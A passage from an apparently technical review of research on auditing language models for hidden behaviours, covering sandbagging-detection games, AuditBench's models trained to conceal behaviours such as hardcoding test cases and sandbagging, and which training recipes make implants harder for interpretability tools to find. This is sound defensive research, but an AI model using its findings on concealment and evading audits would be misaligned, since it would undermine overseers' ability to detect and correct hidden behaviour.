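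In the main game, the auditors had 160 person-hours and classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbaggers and accused all three benign models of sandbagging. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they got two right. Someone who flipped a coin for each model would get at most one right 19% of the time, so the first result is only weak evidence that the auditors did worse than chance. Taylor and colleagues accept that one team of auditors and ten models, five of them from a trial game, are too few to estimate detection rates.

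In a 2026 exercise at the AI company Anthropic, a person working with an automated agent did better, identifying all three models that engaged in overt sabotage and flagging neither of the two benign ones. Random guessing would classify all five correctly only 3% of the time, but overt sabotage is presumably easier to detect than behaviour that a model hides.

People can't replay a game once they know the answer, so comparing a dozen tools this way would take a dozen new teams. An automated auditor can start each investigation with no memory of earlier ones, which makes it practical to test many tools on many models.

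### AuditBench's three factors

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench using a *factorial design*, which means they trained a model for every combination of three factors. They combined 14 behaviours with two ways of instilling them and two ways of training models not to confess, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models, all fine-tuned from Llama 3.3 70B.

Some of the behaviours, such as flattery, appear in nearly every conversation, while others appear only in a particular context. A model with "contextual optimism" gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. A model with "hardcode test cases" responds to impossible programming problems by writing code that just returns the expected answers to the visible tests.

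The researchers instilled each behaviour in two ways. *Transcript distillation* fine-tunes a model on 6,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour. Half of them begin with scenarios written around the behaviour, including borderline cases where it should not appear, and half begin with ordinary opening messages. *Synthetic document fine-tuning* fine-tunes a model on 40,000 generated documents describing a fictional AI system, PRISM-4, that has the behaviour.

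All 56 models present themselves as PRISM-4, so a comparison with the original Llama will pick up this identity as well as the behaviour. Comparing AuditBench models with one another avoids the problem.

The second stage trains the models not to admit to their behaviour when questioned. One version uses SFT to imitate replies that reveal nothing. The other uses KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation), which learns from examples labelled good or bad, so it also trains the models against confessing. Each stage trains a LoRA adapter. The researchers freeze the first, which carries the behaviour, and train the second on top of it. Because the second adapter could still cancel the effect of the first, they include 1,000 demonstrations of the behaviour in its training data.

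Sheshadri and colleagues measured how often the models confessed when questioned:

| Method of instilling the behaviour | Training data per behaviour | Confession rate before concealment training | Confession rate after KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript distillation | 6,000 conversations | About 9% | About 1% |
| Synthetic document fine-tuning | 40,000 documents | About 51% | About 2% |

The document-trained models probably confessed more at first because their documents state outright what PRISM-4 does, whereas the transcripts only show it.

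To check that the models had learned the behaviours, the researchers generated scenarios meant to elicit them, and a language model scored each response from 1 to 10. All 56 models scored well above the original Llama.

Two features of the design limit comparisons between its cells. The methods of instilling a behaviour differ in format, number of examples and which models wrote the examples, so any of these differences could explain a gap between methods. Each combination of the three factors also has only one model. Averaging over the 14 behaviours reduces some of the chance variation between training runs, but a result for one behaviour in one cell could be specific to that training run.

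### Success by cell

The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It questions the target model, keeps a log of observations and hypotheses, and finishes with up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counts as a success if another language model judges that at least one guess matches the true behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on every model with each of 13 sets of tools.

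The default agent can only chat with the target and set its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). Each of the other versions adds one tool. The black-box tools include *prefilling*, which fixes the first words of the target's reply, and *user sampling*, which makes the target write a message as if it were the user. In the *scaffolded* versions, a helper model generates 20 or 100 varied situations, runs the target on all of them and returns the results. The white-box tools are the logit lens, a sparse autoencoder, activation oracles and two kinds of steering.

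The default agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs, and the best tool, a scaffolded black-box one, raised this to 58.0%, a gain of 22.5 points. The target's training mattered more than the choice of tool. Success ranged from 22.2% for transcript-trained models with KTO concealment to 51.3% for document-trained models with SFT concealment, a gap of 29.1 points.

Repeating each audit 16 times makes the success rate on a given model fairly precise, but it doesn't add behaviours. If the agent always found some behaviours and never found the others, each cell's average would be based on 14 independent results and have a standard error of about 13 points. Comparisons between cells are more reliable than this standard error suggests, because every cell has the same 14 behaviours.

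### Where white-box tools help and where they hurt

In the easiest cell, activation oracles improved on the default agent for eight of the 14 behaviours. They made a large difference for a model trained to express scepticism about AI regulation when discussing specific laws:

| Tool | Successful runs out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None (default agent) | 0 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 3 |
| Steering towards replies that follow a revealing prefill | 5 |
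| Activation oracle | 14 |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 16 |

The sparse autoencoder found features related to AI governance and regulation, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. White-box tools can therefore lead an auditor to the right questions, but a black-box tool did so more reliably.

None of the white-box tools helped with contextual optimism. Scaffolded user sampling succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on a document-trained model and in all 16 on a transcript-trained one. When the target wrote user messages, some of its invented users mentioned that they worked at Anthropic, because such users were common in its training data. The agent then compared how the target responded to them and to other people. A behaviour that arose gradually from varied training data might not leave such a clue.

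In the hardest cell, agents with an extra tool often did worse than the default agent. The tools produced little useful information there and drew the agent away from questions that might have worked.

If AuditBench had contained only document-trained models with SFT concealment, white-box tools would have looked more useful than they do on the full suite. The designers chose to weight the four cells equally in the averages over all 56 models, without estimating how common each kind of model is. Nobody knows which cell's behaviours, if any, resemble those that ordinary training might produce by accident.

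Newer tools show the same dependence on training. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) starts from the offset Δ between a fine-tuned weight matrix and the original. Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of simple matrices in order of size:

Δ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term has rank 1, and the numbers s₁, s₂ and so on give their sizes. The method keeps only the first term, on the theory that the implanted behaviour is concentrated there. It improved substantially on earlier methods for document-trained models but stayed near the baseline for transcript-trained ones. The first term may capture 40,000 documents about one subject better than 6,000 conversations that covered many subjects and began with ordinary messages half the time. The paper also describes a black-box method that exaggerates the differences between the model's next-token scores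 and those of a reference model. That method performed about as well, so the gain doesn't necessarily require access to the weights.

Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, present a method that improves the training of a tool that makes models describe their own behaviour. They tested it on 56 AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B, a smaller open model, and likewise found that its benefit varied between the cells.

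### The tool-to-agent gap

Several tools revealed relevant evidence but did not help the agent much. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap*. To measure it, they ran each tool without the agent, asked a language model whether the output pointed to the hidden behaviour, and compared the result with the agent's success when it had the same tool.

One cause was that agents underused good tools. They typically tried user sampling only five to ten times before returning to ordinary questions, even when told to use it often. When prefilling, they often supplied words the target would probably have written anyway. The scaffolded versions partly solve these problems by generating many varied inputs automatically.

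Misleading output was another cause. Steering a model towards honesty sometimes made it report faults it didn't have, and agents wasted time following these up. Agents that received summaries from Petri, an automated system for running test conversations, reliably found what Petri had found but missed behaviours that the default agent would have noticed.

It is also harder to think of the right hypothesis than to recognise it. For a model that hardcodes test cases, the sparse autoencoder produced a feature about the format of competitive programming problems. Someone who already knows about the hardcoding can see that this feature is relevant, but agents mostly kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

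The size of the gap depends on how researchers measure it. In one of the tests without an agent, the judge, unlike the agent, already knew the true behaviour, which makes weak clues easier to recognise. For the sparse autoencoder, those tests also used a single prompt, whereas the agent had to read features from 50. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the agent's skill at using the tool. A more capable agent than Claude Haiku 4.5 might also close some of the gap.

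### Tuning, guessing and false alarms

Three other choices affect the meaning of AuditBench's scores.

The researchers tuned several white-box tools on 12 development models, choosing, for example, the strength of steering and the thresholds for filtering the output of the sparse autoencoder and the logit lens. The final averages cover all 56 models, so they appear to include the development models. If tuning raised a tool's success on those 12 models by ten points and had no effect elsewhere, its average over the whole suite would be 2.1 points too high. This bias would favour the white-box tools, so it can't explain why the black-box tools did better.

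It could, however, distort the comparison between SFT and KTO. All 12 development models had SFT concealment, so they make up 43% of the SFT models and none of the KTO models. The same ten-point benefit would raise a white-box tool's average on the SFT half of the suite by 4.3 points and leave its average on the KTO half unchanged. Choosing development models from all four cells and leaving them out of the final scores would avoid both problems.

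Allowing the agent ten guesses is generous for a suite with 14 behaviours. An auditor who knew the list could submit the same ten behaviours every time and be right for 40 of the 56 models (71%) without investigating, which would beat the best tool. The list has been public since early 2026, so a newer language model might have learned it during training. Anyone who uses such a model as the auditor should check for this or add unpublished behaviours.

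The suite also has no clean models. An agent loses nothing by making nine false accusations if its tenth guess is right, so the scores measure how often it finds a behaviour but not how often it raises a false alarm. This matters because auditors in the sandbagging game accused every benign model. A matching set of clean models would need the PRISM-4 identity and the same concealment training.

### An accidental artefact

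AuditBench also has a nuisance factor that its builders created by mistake. They used a language model to search 11,060 transcripts of the agent's investigations for behaviours that nobody had intended to train. In 2,240 of them (about 20%), the target continued past the end of its reply and invented the user's next message. All but five of these transcripts came from models with KTO concealment.

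The cause was a bug in the KTO data. On average, 11.2% of the training pairs contained a user's message where the model's reply should have been. Because this happened only in the examples labelled as good, KTO trained the models to write user messages. The SFT data had no such examples, and the SFT models did not learn to do this.

The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments. They then sampled 200 responses to each of 20 prompts from the version that had been most affected. The share of responses with invented user messages fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the few remaining cases were classifier errors.

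Crossing the factors helped to trace the fault to the KTO data rather than to any one behaviour, because every behaviour existed in both an SFT and a KTO version. If the builders had used KTO only on implanted models and compared them with ordinary clean ones, the invented messages would have been a confounder.

The repair changed the main results little. The default agent's success rate fell from about 37% to 35.5%, and scaffolded black-box tools remained the best. But one tool's score from before the repair should not be compared with another's from after it. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used AuditBench's agent to test an adapter that makes models report their own behaviour. Its reported success rate was 59%, against 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. These figures predate the corrected results, so the 59% does not show that the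 adapter beats the tool that now scores 58.0%.

The researchers looked for other side effects in three of the retrained models. On average, these models kept 95.4% of the original model's performance on instruction-following tests. They sometimes made up facts about PRISM-4, such as its exact size, or drifted off topic. The researchers consider such effects normal for narrow fine-tuning.

### Screening the implants

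A model can show a behaviour more often than its base model does and still show it too rarely for a fair test. If an auditor then misses the behaviour, the cause may be the implant rather than the auditing tool. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) addressed this by *preregistering* two entry requirements, that is, setting them in advance. A model had to show its behaviour on more than 50% of the prompts designed to trigger it. The 95% confidence interval for the increase over the base model's rate also had to lie entirely above 20 percentage points.

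They applied these rules to 13 transcript-trained AuditBench models with KTO concealment, all based on Qwen3-14B, and seven passed:

| Passed | Failed |
|---|---|
| Scepticism about AI regulation | Agreeing with users' mistakes |
| Concern for animal welfare | Flattery |
| Contextual optimism | Self-promotion |
| Invented citations | Secret loyalty to Russia |
| Encouraging emotional attachment | Hiding messages about AI welfare in data |
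| Defending the dignity of objects | Writing reward functions that are easy to exploit |
| Hardcoding test cases | |

This does not contradict the earlier check, in which all 56 Llama models scored above their base. A model that shows a behaviour on 40% of relevant prompts, when its base does so on 10%, is clearly above the baseline but fails the first requirement. The screening also used a different base model, Qwen. Flattery and self-promotion were among the easiest behaviours to find on Llama because they appeared in nearly every response, but neither passed the screening on Qwen. Flattery may have failed because the original Qwen already flatters users, which leaves little room for a difference. A behaviour that was successfully implanted in one base model may therefore not be a suitable test case in another.

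The screening was done for an experiment on a new auditing method, *limited-parameter fine-tuning*, which trains a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour while updating only a small, random share of its adapter's weights. A model that already has the behaviour should learn it more easily than one that does not. Kane and colleagues used 200 examples related to each hidden behaviour but not identical to it. All seven models learned the new behaviour more easily than the original Qwen, and the difference was clearest when 10% to 20% of the adapter's weights were trainable.

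The screening makes this result easier to interpret but narrows its scope. The seven models that passed had the clearest behaviours, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work on the six that failed. The comparison is also confounded, because the AuditBench models had already been through two stages of fine-tuning and the original Qwen had been through neither.

In a separate experiment on Qwen3-8B, Kane and colleagues used better controls. They trained five models to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers, and paired each with a control that received similar prompts but was trained to behave well every time. The controls had only half as many training examples, so training length still differed. To test the method without controls, the researchers fine-tuned each of the five misbehaving models on examples of all five behaviours.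 Four of the models learned their own behaviour far more readily than the other behaviours, which extra training alone would not explain. The same test on the seven AuditBench models would cover 49 combinations of model and behaviour and show whether they do the same.

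## Experiments that change how a property is implanted

In AuditBench, an auditor's success depended more on how the target model was trained than on the auditing tool. But AuditBench did not match expression rates between training methods, so differences in those rates could explain part of this effect. A better-controlled experiment implants one behaviour with several *recipes* (combinations of a training objective and a data pipeline) and adjusts each recipe until the rates match.

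### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

These experiments respond to a worry that model organisms are unrealistically easy to interpret. Researchers usually build them by fine-tuning a finished model on a single subject, whereas companies train their models on many subjects at once. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that narrow training changes a model's activations even on text unrelated to the implant.

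The study covered 33 organisms based on seven models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, for example that cakes should bake at 450°F. Six were trained on harmful advice about medicine, sport or money, six were trained to play a guessing game with a secret word, and one showed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers.

The researchers ran each organism and its original model on 10,000 passages of ordinary text. For each of the first five tokens, they calculated the average difference between the two models' activations in the middle layer:

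δ = average of (fine-tuned activation − original activation)

They read this vector mainly in two ways. The first was to steer the organism with δ on unrelated prompts. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the steered cat model wrote about coffee for cat lovers. The second was *Patchscope*, which inserts δ into a prompt that makes the model repeat tokens, so that its next-token prediction gives words related to the vector. At the most informative position, 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were related to the training data.

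An agent based on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each organism had been trained on, and another model graded its answers from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant that the agent had found the broad subject, and higher grades required details:

| Information available to the agent | Organisms with grade 2 or higher | Organisms with grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of δ, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
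| Readings of δ, up to 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| No readings of δ, up to 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

Ordinary chat training left little or no trace of this kind, so the cause seems to be the narrowness of the data rather than fine-tuning in general. The traces were also strong enough that the agent did about as well when the researchers calculated δ from the pretrained model before chat training, even though δ then included all the effects of that training too.

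Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting, because a model trained only on documents about cakes can lower its error by representing "cakes" all the time. To test this, they replaced the component of the organism's activation along δ with the original model's component. For example, if δ points along the first coordinate, and the activations are (5, 2) in the organism and (1, 3) in the original, the result is (1, 2). This worsened predictions on the fine-tuning data in all three models they tested. It improved predictions on ordinary text in two of them, as expected if the models had overfit. In the third, a Gemma model, the effect on ordinary text was no larger than when they replaced components along directions unrelated to the implant.

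If narrow training data causes the traces, broader data should weaken them. The researchers kept 40,000 documents about the false facts and added different amounts of web text. Even 4,000 passages reduced the traces considerably. With 40,000, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2.

But the organisms also learned the false facts less well, especially a small Llama model whose trace had almost disappeared with 4,000 added passages. Training on fewer documents, without any web text, also weakened both the trace and the learning of the false facts, so part of the benefit of mixing may come from a weaker implant.

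### Three quirks and seven recipes

Szablewski and colleagues controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They gave small language models three harmless quirks: believing eight false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used two base models, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, and trained all the weights rather than LoRA adapters.

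Six of the researchers' seven recipes, which they call *post-hoc*, train a finished model on transcripts, synthetic documents or DPO pairs, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, *integrated DPO*, puts the quirk into the model's original training. Because OLMo's developers published their training data, the researchers could return to the model as it was before its DPO stage and repeat that stage with the quirk added. Fewer than 2.5% of the roughly 378,000 preference pairs carried the quirk. This recipe is closer to how a company might accidentally instil a behaviour through a small part of a large dataset.

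Three quirks, seven recipes and two base models give 42 organisms. Another 14 repeat the OLMo cake recipes with the training data in a different order, and five use a different source of submarine data, for a total of 61.

The researchers also made 96 *students* by distillation, that is, by fine-tuning a clean model on another model's answers. There were eight kinds of teacher: organisms from each of the seven recipes, and ordinary models prompted to show the quirk. The researchers used each kind of teacher for each of the three quirks, with two base models for the students, and trained with and without unrelated data (8 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 96). Teacher and student always had different base models, which avoids *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated output of a model with the same base, as the cat-loving model did from numbers.

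### How closely the expression rates match

To match the organisms, the researchers adjusted the learning rate and the number of training examples. They then measured expression rates on 435 new prompts per quirk. The rates for OLMo were:

| Quirk | Clean model | Integrated DPO | Post-hoc recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| False facts about cakes | 3.2% | 30.6% | 23.4–30.6% |
| Italian food | 3.0% | 11.5% | 9.2–14.5% |
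| Submarines | 20.7% | 80.5% | 74.9–77.5% |

The table leaves out the submarine models trained on documents. The researchers excluded them from their main results because a language model could often guess the quirk from only their ordinary answers to unrelated prompts. For the other organisms, such guesses nearly always failed. The quirks also appeared in at most 1.0% of control responses in unrelated conversations.

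Most organisms were within six percentage points of the integrated version. This is a close match for submarines but a loose one for Italian food, where one recipe raised the rate by 6.2 points over the clean model's 3.0% and another raised it by 11.5, almost twice as much.

Matching expression rates also makes other factors differ. Among the post-hoc OLMo submarine models in the table, the number of training examples ranged from 368 to 3,040. If one recipe instils a behaviour with less training than another, a builder can't match both expression rate and amount of training. A difference between recipes in this study may therefore be due to the objective, the data, or the amount of training needed to reach the target rate.

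An expression rate also depends on the prompts and the judge, so rates from different studies are not interchangeable, even for the same model. Wang and colleagues later examined the same organisms and reported a rate of about 71% for two of the cake models, more than twice the highest rate in the original measurements.

### Which organisms were hardest to read

The main comparison used activation oracles on the difference between an organism's activations and those of its reference model, with prompts unrelated to the quirk. A language model read the oracle's descriptions and guessed the quirk, and judges checked the guess. On average, they accepted 41.1% of guesses for the trained organisms but only 16.3% for students of trained teachers:

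| Models | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| All trained organisms | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO organisms | 10.8% |
| All students of trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Students of transcript-trained teachers | 28.9% |
| Students of document-trained teachers | 21.7% |
| Students of post-hoc DPO teachers | 6.0% |
| Students of integrated DPO teachers | 4.8% |

Students were harder to read for every quirk and both base models, with drops of 5.3 to 55.0 points. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that post-hoc training data have an unnatural style, which leaves a trace in the organism. A student learns from text written in the teacher's usual style, so it may acquire the quirk without that trace. This explanation is untested. The study also included no pairs of models with the same base, so it doesn't show whether distillation would have the same effect between them.

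Distillation from a post-hoc DPO teacher produced models at least as hard to interpret as those from integrated DPO. It also needs far less computing power and no access to the base model's original training data.

Integrated DPO gave the lowest or nearly the lowest scores for oracles and steering for every quirk and base model. The ranking of the other recipes changed between quirks, tools and sometimes base models, so a builder can't assume that the "hard" recipes for one quirk will be hard for another.

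The logit lens gave one apparent exception. In the middle layer, it assigned 2.4% of its probability to food-related tokens for the integrated Italian-food model, more than for the Italian-food models made with other recipes. But the researchers report that middle-layer scores for this quirk did not exceed their noise floor, which they estimated by applying each quirk's judge to models with other quirks, for example by counting the "submarine" tokens the judge found in a cake model.

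Sparse autoencoders hardly worked. On unrelated prompts, only one of the 12 Gemma organisms tested scored above the noise floor, at 0.062 compared with 0.057. All 12 tests used the same ready-made autoencoder for a single layer, so another autoencoder might do better.

### Unrelated data, data sources and data order

Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect once expression rates matched. In eight comparisons between OLMo organisms, mixing made activation oracles substantially less accurate in two, substantially more accurate in two, and made little difference in four. Among the students, mixing lowered accuracy by 17.4 points when the teacher had trained on transcripts and raised it by 9.8 points when the teacher had trained on documents.

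This need not contradict Minder and colleagues, because they kept the number of false-fact documents the same and let the facts become weaker, while Szablewski and colleagues kept the expression rate roughly the same and let the number of quirk examples change. Among the OLMo cake models made with post-hoc DPO, the unmixed version was trained on 2,688 quirk examples and the mixed version on 6,752, half of its 13,504 total. The mixed version therefore needed about 2.5 times as many quirk examples to reach a similar rate, and the extra examples may have restored the trace that the unrelated data would otherwise have weakened.

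The unrelated data also differed. Minder and colleagues added web text, while Szablewski and colleagues used web text for the document-trained models and a collection of chat data for the rest. About 36% of that collection consisted of duplicates, so Szablewski and colleagues' mixed models trained on less varied data than intended.

The source of the quirk data also mattered. For the original submarine organisms, the researchers rewrote answers from existing datasets to mention submarines. For a second set, a language model generated both the questions and the answers. The second set was usually harder to read, and the difference was clearest with steering and the logit lens. Expression rates were similar for most recipes, but the mixed transcript model's rate was 76.6% with the original data and 67.8% with the generated data.

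The researchers ran each OLMo cake recipe with three data orders, and the scores varied much less between orders than between recipes. However, the cake quirk was hard to read in most models, and scores near zero have little room to vary. Every post-hoc run also started from the same trained weights, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with a different pretraining seed.

### Damage to released organisms

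Two model organisms can show a behaviour equally often even if one has become a much worse model in other respects. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, a June 2026 research note by Daniel Tan and colleagues, reports tests of three released collections: models trained to play characters, models that became broadly harmful after training on narrow harmful data, and AuditBench.

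Most organisms still did well on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. But nearly all had less consistent preferences than their base models, and many were worse at following instructions and predicting web text. None stayed close to its base model on all the tests.

Some AuditBench organisms also revealed their training data. Tan and colleagues collected 18,584 responses from document-trained Qwen3-14B versions, without the system prompt that introduces the model as PRISM-4. Of these responses, 15.2% still mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional developer. For example, when asked what had inspired the author of an unnamed book, the flattery model gave a response about PRISM-4's habit of praising people.

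In a sample of 300 such responses, 41% had no connection to the prompt, and about half of those also described the hidden behaviour. So roughly 3% of all responses (15.2% × 41% × ½) described the behaviour unprompted, and an auditor could find it by collecting a few hundred responses and searching for odd ones. Another group reported in a comment on the note that a tool based on this idea found 73% of AuditBench's behaviours on average, and nearly all of those in document-trained models. A model that had learned to deceive in some other way would probably not leave such clues, so these results provide little evidence of how well the tool would work on that model.

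Other evidence in the note is weaker. The AuditBench model trained to defer to users wrote its reasoning in the correct format only 56% of the time, compared with 100% for the original Qwen. One of AuditBench's builders replied that they had deliberately trained the Qwen models without reasoning and had based their main results on Llama. Another commenter argued that predicting web text is a poor test of a chat model, and that a model trained to be poetic or humorous will naturally follow some instructions less exactly. This objection is reasonable for organisms implanted with a change of character, but it doesn't explain the leaked training data.

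### Checking capability and naturalness

In *How to train your model organism*, Wang and colleagues turned these concerns into a set of checks. An organism should show its behaviour when the trigger is present and not when it is absent. It should also resemble its base model in four other respects, each with a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means no measurable damage:

- **Knowledge** is its MMLU score divided by the base model's.
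- **Chat quality** is the same ratio for MT-Bench, a test in which a language model grades conversations.
- **Reasoning naturalness** depends on how often a classifier can tell the organism's written solutions to maths problems from the base model's. If the classifier is right with frequency d, the score is 2(1 − d), so guessing (d = 0.5) gives 1 and perfect identification gives 0.
- **Activation naturalness** is 1 minus the share of Patchscope tokens that relate to the implant, using the method of Minder and colleagues.

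They applied these checks to the 80 Pando models before and after retraining each one with DPO on the same tree. The averages were:

| Check | Original SFT models | DPO models |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Chat quality | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Reasoning naturalness | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Activation naturalness | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The largest difference was in reasoning, even though neither version had trained on maths. The original models had learned to answer with just "yes" or "no", which evidently changed how they wrote about other subjects.

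The researchers also trained new organisms with biases that a medical model might plausibly learn. One diagnoses rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, another recommends aggressive treatment for young patients, and a third recommends low doses for Asian patients. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on generated exam questions, including *counterfactual* ones in which the patient belonged to another group and the medically correct answer was marked as correct.

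DPO again caused less damage, mainly to medical knowledge. This may be because its objective discourages the model from moving far from the base model, but adding an explicit penalty for such movement to SFT did not noticeably improve results on the checks. The researchers' version of DPO also included a term that directly raises the probability of the preferred answer. Of the 24 training configurations that used no chat data, 13 successfully instilled the bias with this term, but only two did without it.

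Adding chat data made reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, because the models adopted the style of the added text. After training with one chat dataset, 11.1% of maths solutions contained bullet lists, up from 1.5% for the base model. Wang and colleagues therefore advise against mixing in chat data by default, but Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much unrelated data as possible while still implanting the property.

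The two recommendations address different problems. The medical organisms had almost no readable traces to begin with, so mixing in unrelated data could only do harm. The document-trained cake models from the Lottery had traces, and mixing did not remove them. Without mixing, 22.5% of Patchscope tokens were related to the quirk, compared with 25.2% with it. A builder should therefore check for traces both before and after mixing.

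### Merging toward the base model

Wang and colleagues also propose a way to repair an organism after training. They average its weights W₁ with those of the base model W₀:

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

Merging the organism with the base model shrinks the organism's offset from the base model, Δ, to qΔ, so q = 1 gives the organism and q = 0 gives the base model. For a LoRA adapter, this means multiplying the scaling constant α by q. Merging requires no further training, so a builder can make a series of models from one training run.

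Merging can also weaken the implant. In one organism with the age bias, the expression rate was 72% at q = 1 and 74% to 76% at slightly lower values of q. It fell below the researchers' 60% threshold only at q = 0.6 and lower. The test set had 50 questions, so the increase amounts to one or two answers and is probably due to chance.

That organism looks more robust than most. The researchers merged their DPO models at five values of q from 0.5 to 0.9 and kept those that still passed the thresholds for showing the bias with the trigger and not without it:

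| Bias | DPO models that passed | Merged models that passed | Average score of passing DPO models | Average score of passing merged models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 8 of 36 | 13 of 135 | 0.958 | 0.970 |
| Race | 14 of 18 | 24 of 90 | 0.982 | 0.987 |
| Gender | 12 of 18 | 21 of 90 | 0.980 | 0.983 |

The scores are averages of the four checks and accuracy on medical questions. If all 14 successful race-bias models had kept their bias at every q from 0.6 to 0.9, at least 56 merged models would have passed, but only 24 did. Merging therefore made many successful implants too weak, so the builder has to measure expression again at each q.

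The gain in the checks was also small, between 0.003 and 0.012 points. Replacing SFT with DPO had a larger effect, between 0.030 and 0.043. Merging may be more useful for badly damaged organisms, which have more to recover.

The merge probably does little to hide an implant from tools that compare a model with its base. Shrinking Δ should, to a first approximation, shrink the activation difference without changing its direction. Steering and Patchscope both rescale that difference before using it, so they could largely undo the merge. Auditing the same organism at several values of q would test this.

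### Do realistic organisms hide a quirk or reveal it?

The Lottery results suggest that realistic training makes a quirk harder to find. Wang and colleagues, however, found that the logit lens often worked better on organisms that had stayed close to their base model. They reran two tools on 19 OLMo organisms from the Lottery and correlated the results with their checks, after removing average differences between quirks:

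| Tool | Correlation with knowledge | Correlation with chat quality |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle, difference from base | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Activation oracle, organism alone | −0.31 | −0.20 |
| Logit lens, difference from base | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Logit lens, organism alone | 0.76 | 0.61 |

Wang and colleagues found strong correlations only when they applied the logit lens to the organism alone. They found almost no relationship when they used tools based on the difference from the base model, which is the kind of tool behind the main Lottery results. So the two studies largely agree where they used the same kind of tool.

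The submarine organisms show how much this choice matters. Szablewski and colleagues report how much probability the logit lens gave to submarine-related tokens in each case:

| Recipe | Expression rate | Difference from base, last layer | Organism alone, middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 3.4% | 0.081% |
| Post-hoc DPO, mixed | 77.5% | 9.5% | 0.051% |
| Post-hoc DPO, unmixed | 74.9% | 20.8% | 0.054% |
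| Transcripts, mixed | 76.6% | 16.2% | 0.024% |
| Transcripts, unmixed | 75.2% | 68.7% | 0.024% |

Integrated DPO appears to be the hardest recipe to read in one column and the easiest in the other. How often the models showed their quirks can't explain the reversal, because both columns describe the same models. It can't explain the low score of 3.4% either, since the integrated model showed its quirk most often.

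The scores in the last column are tiny, and Szablewski and colleagues place them at or below the noise floor. The tokens counted toward them may also have little to do with the quirk. In Wang and colleagues' list of the tokens that their judge counted as relevant for the integrated model, 12 of the 20 occurrences were "/sub", which may well be part of a file path. "Ships", "defenders" and "Buccane" appeared for all five recipes, so they may come from the base model rather than the quirk. If the clean OLMo model produces the same tokens, a high score in this column shows only that an organism has changed little, and that alone would explain the correlation with the capability checks.

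The training objective could also explain the correlation. DPO organisms had higher capability and logit-lens scores than SFT organisms. After adjustment for the quirk, a randomly chosen DPO organism had a higher logit-lens score than a randomly chosen SFT organism 96% of the time. With only 19 organisms, it is hard to separate the effect of capability from other effects of DPO.

Pando provides better evidence that damage can interfere with the logit lens, because each retrained model follows the same tree as its original. Wang and colleagues tested whether the models whose capabilities recovered most also became easiest to audit. For the logit lens, changes in the four checks explained 25% of the variation in improvement beyond what tree depth explained. One model's rule depended mainly on whether a car was a BMW or a Toyota. Before retraining, the auditor missed the brand in four of five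 runs and proposed a rule based only on price, which was 56% accurate. After retraining, the auditor found rules based on brand and price in four of five runs, and these were 74% to 77% accurate.

Comparing models within pairs matters because rules differ in difficulty, which can distort comparisons across pairs. Among the original Pando models, audits of more capable models succeeded more often with nearly every tool. This was true even for an auditor that saw only ten of the model's answers, which the model's general ability could not have helped. The correlation arose because some deep trees reduce to a simple rule about one field, which is easier to guess and does less damage to the model's general ability when learned. Once the researchers adjusted for how well a single field could predict the answers, the correlations largely disappeared.

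Even within pairs, only one of the nine auditing methods tested, the logit lens, showed a robust relationship. For RelP, the gradient method that did best in the original Pando study, larger gains in chat quality went with smaller gains in accuracy, although the overall relationship was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

Results from the medical organisms are also mixed. Wang and colleagues read them with the *Jacobian lens*, a version of the logit lens that corrects for changes in representation between layers. Among race-bias organisms, the lens revealed more about the bias in those with better medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49). Among gender-bias organisms, it revealed less in those with better chat quality (−0.40). The organisms only had to express their bias above a minimum rate, so some may have been easier to read because their bias was stronger.

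Researchers could use a merged series to distinguish these explanations. They could take one badly damaged organism, shrink its offset in several steps, and apply the logit lens to each model, both alone and as a difference from the base. The base model, at q = 0, would show which tokens appear without an implant. Because merging can lower the expression rate, each merged model would also need a comparison organism that reached the same rate through shorter training.

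## Tools trained on many models, and transfer beyond the population

A meta-model learns from one set of models and then has to work on another, so the choice of recipe affects both what it learns and how well it transfers. If all its training models come from one recipe, it may learn to recognise signs of that recipe, which will be missing from models made in other ways. Meta-models vary greatly in size. *Why I'm excited about meta-models for interpretability* describes linear probes, which predict a property from a weighted sum of activations, as the simplest kind and fine-tuned language models as much more complex.

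### How a meta-model learns

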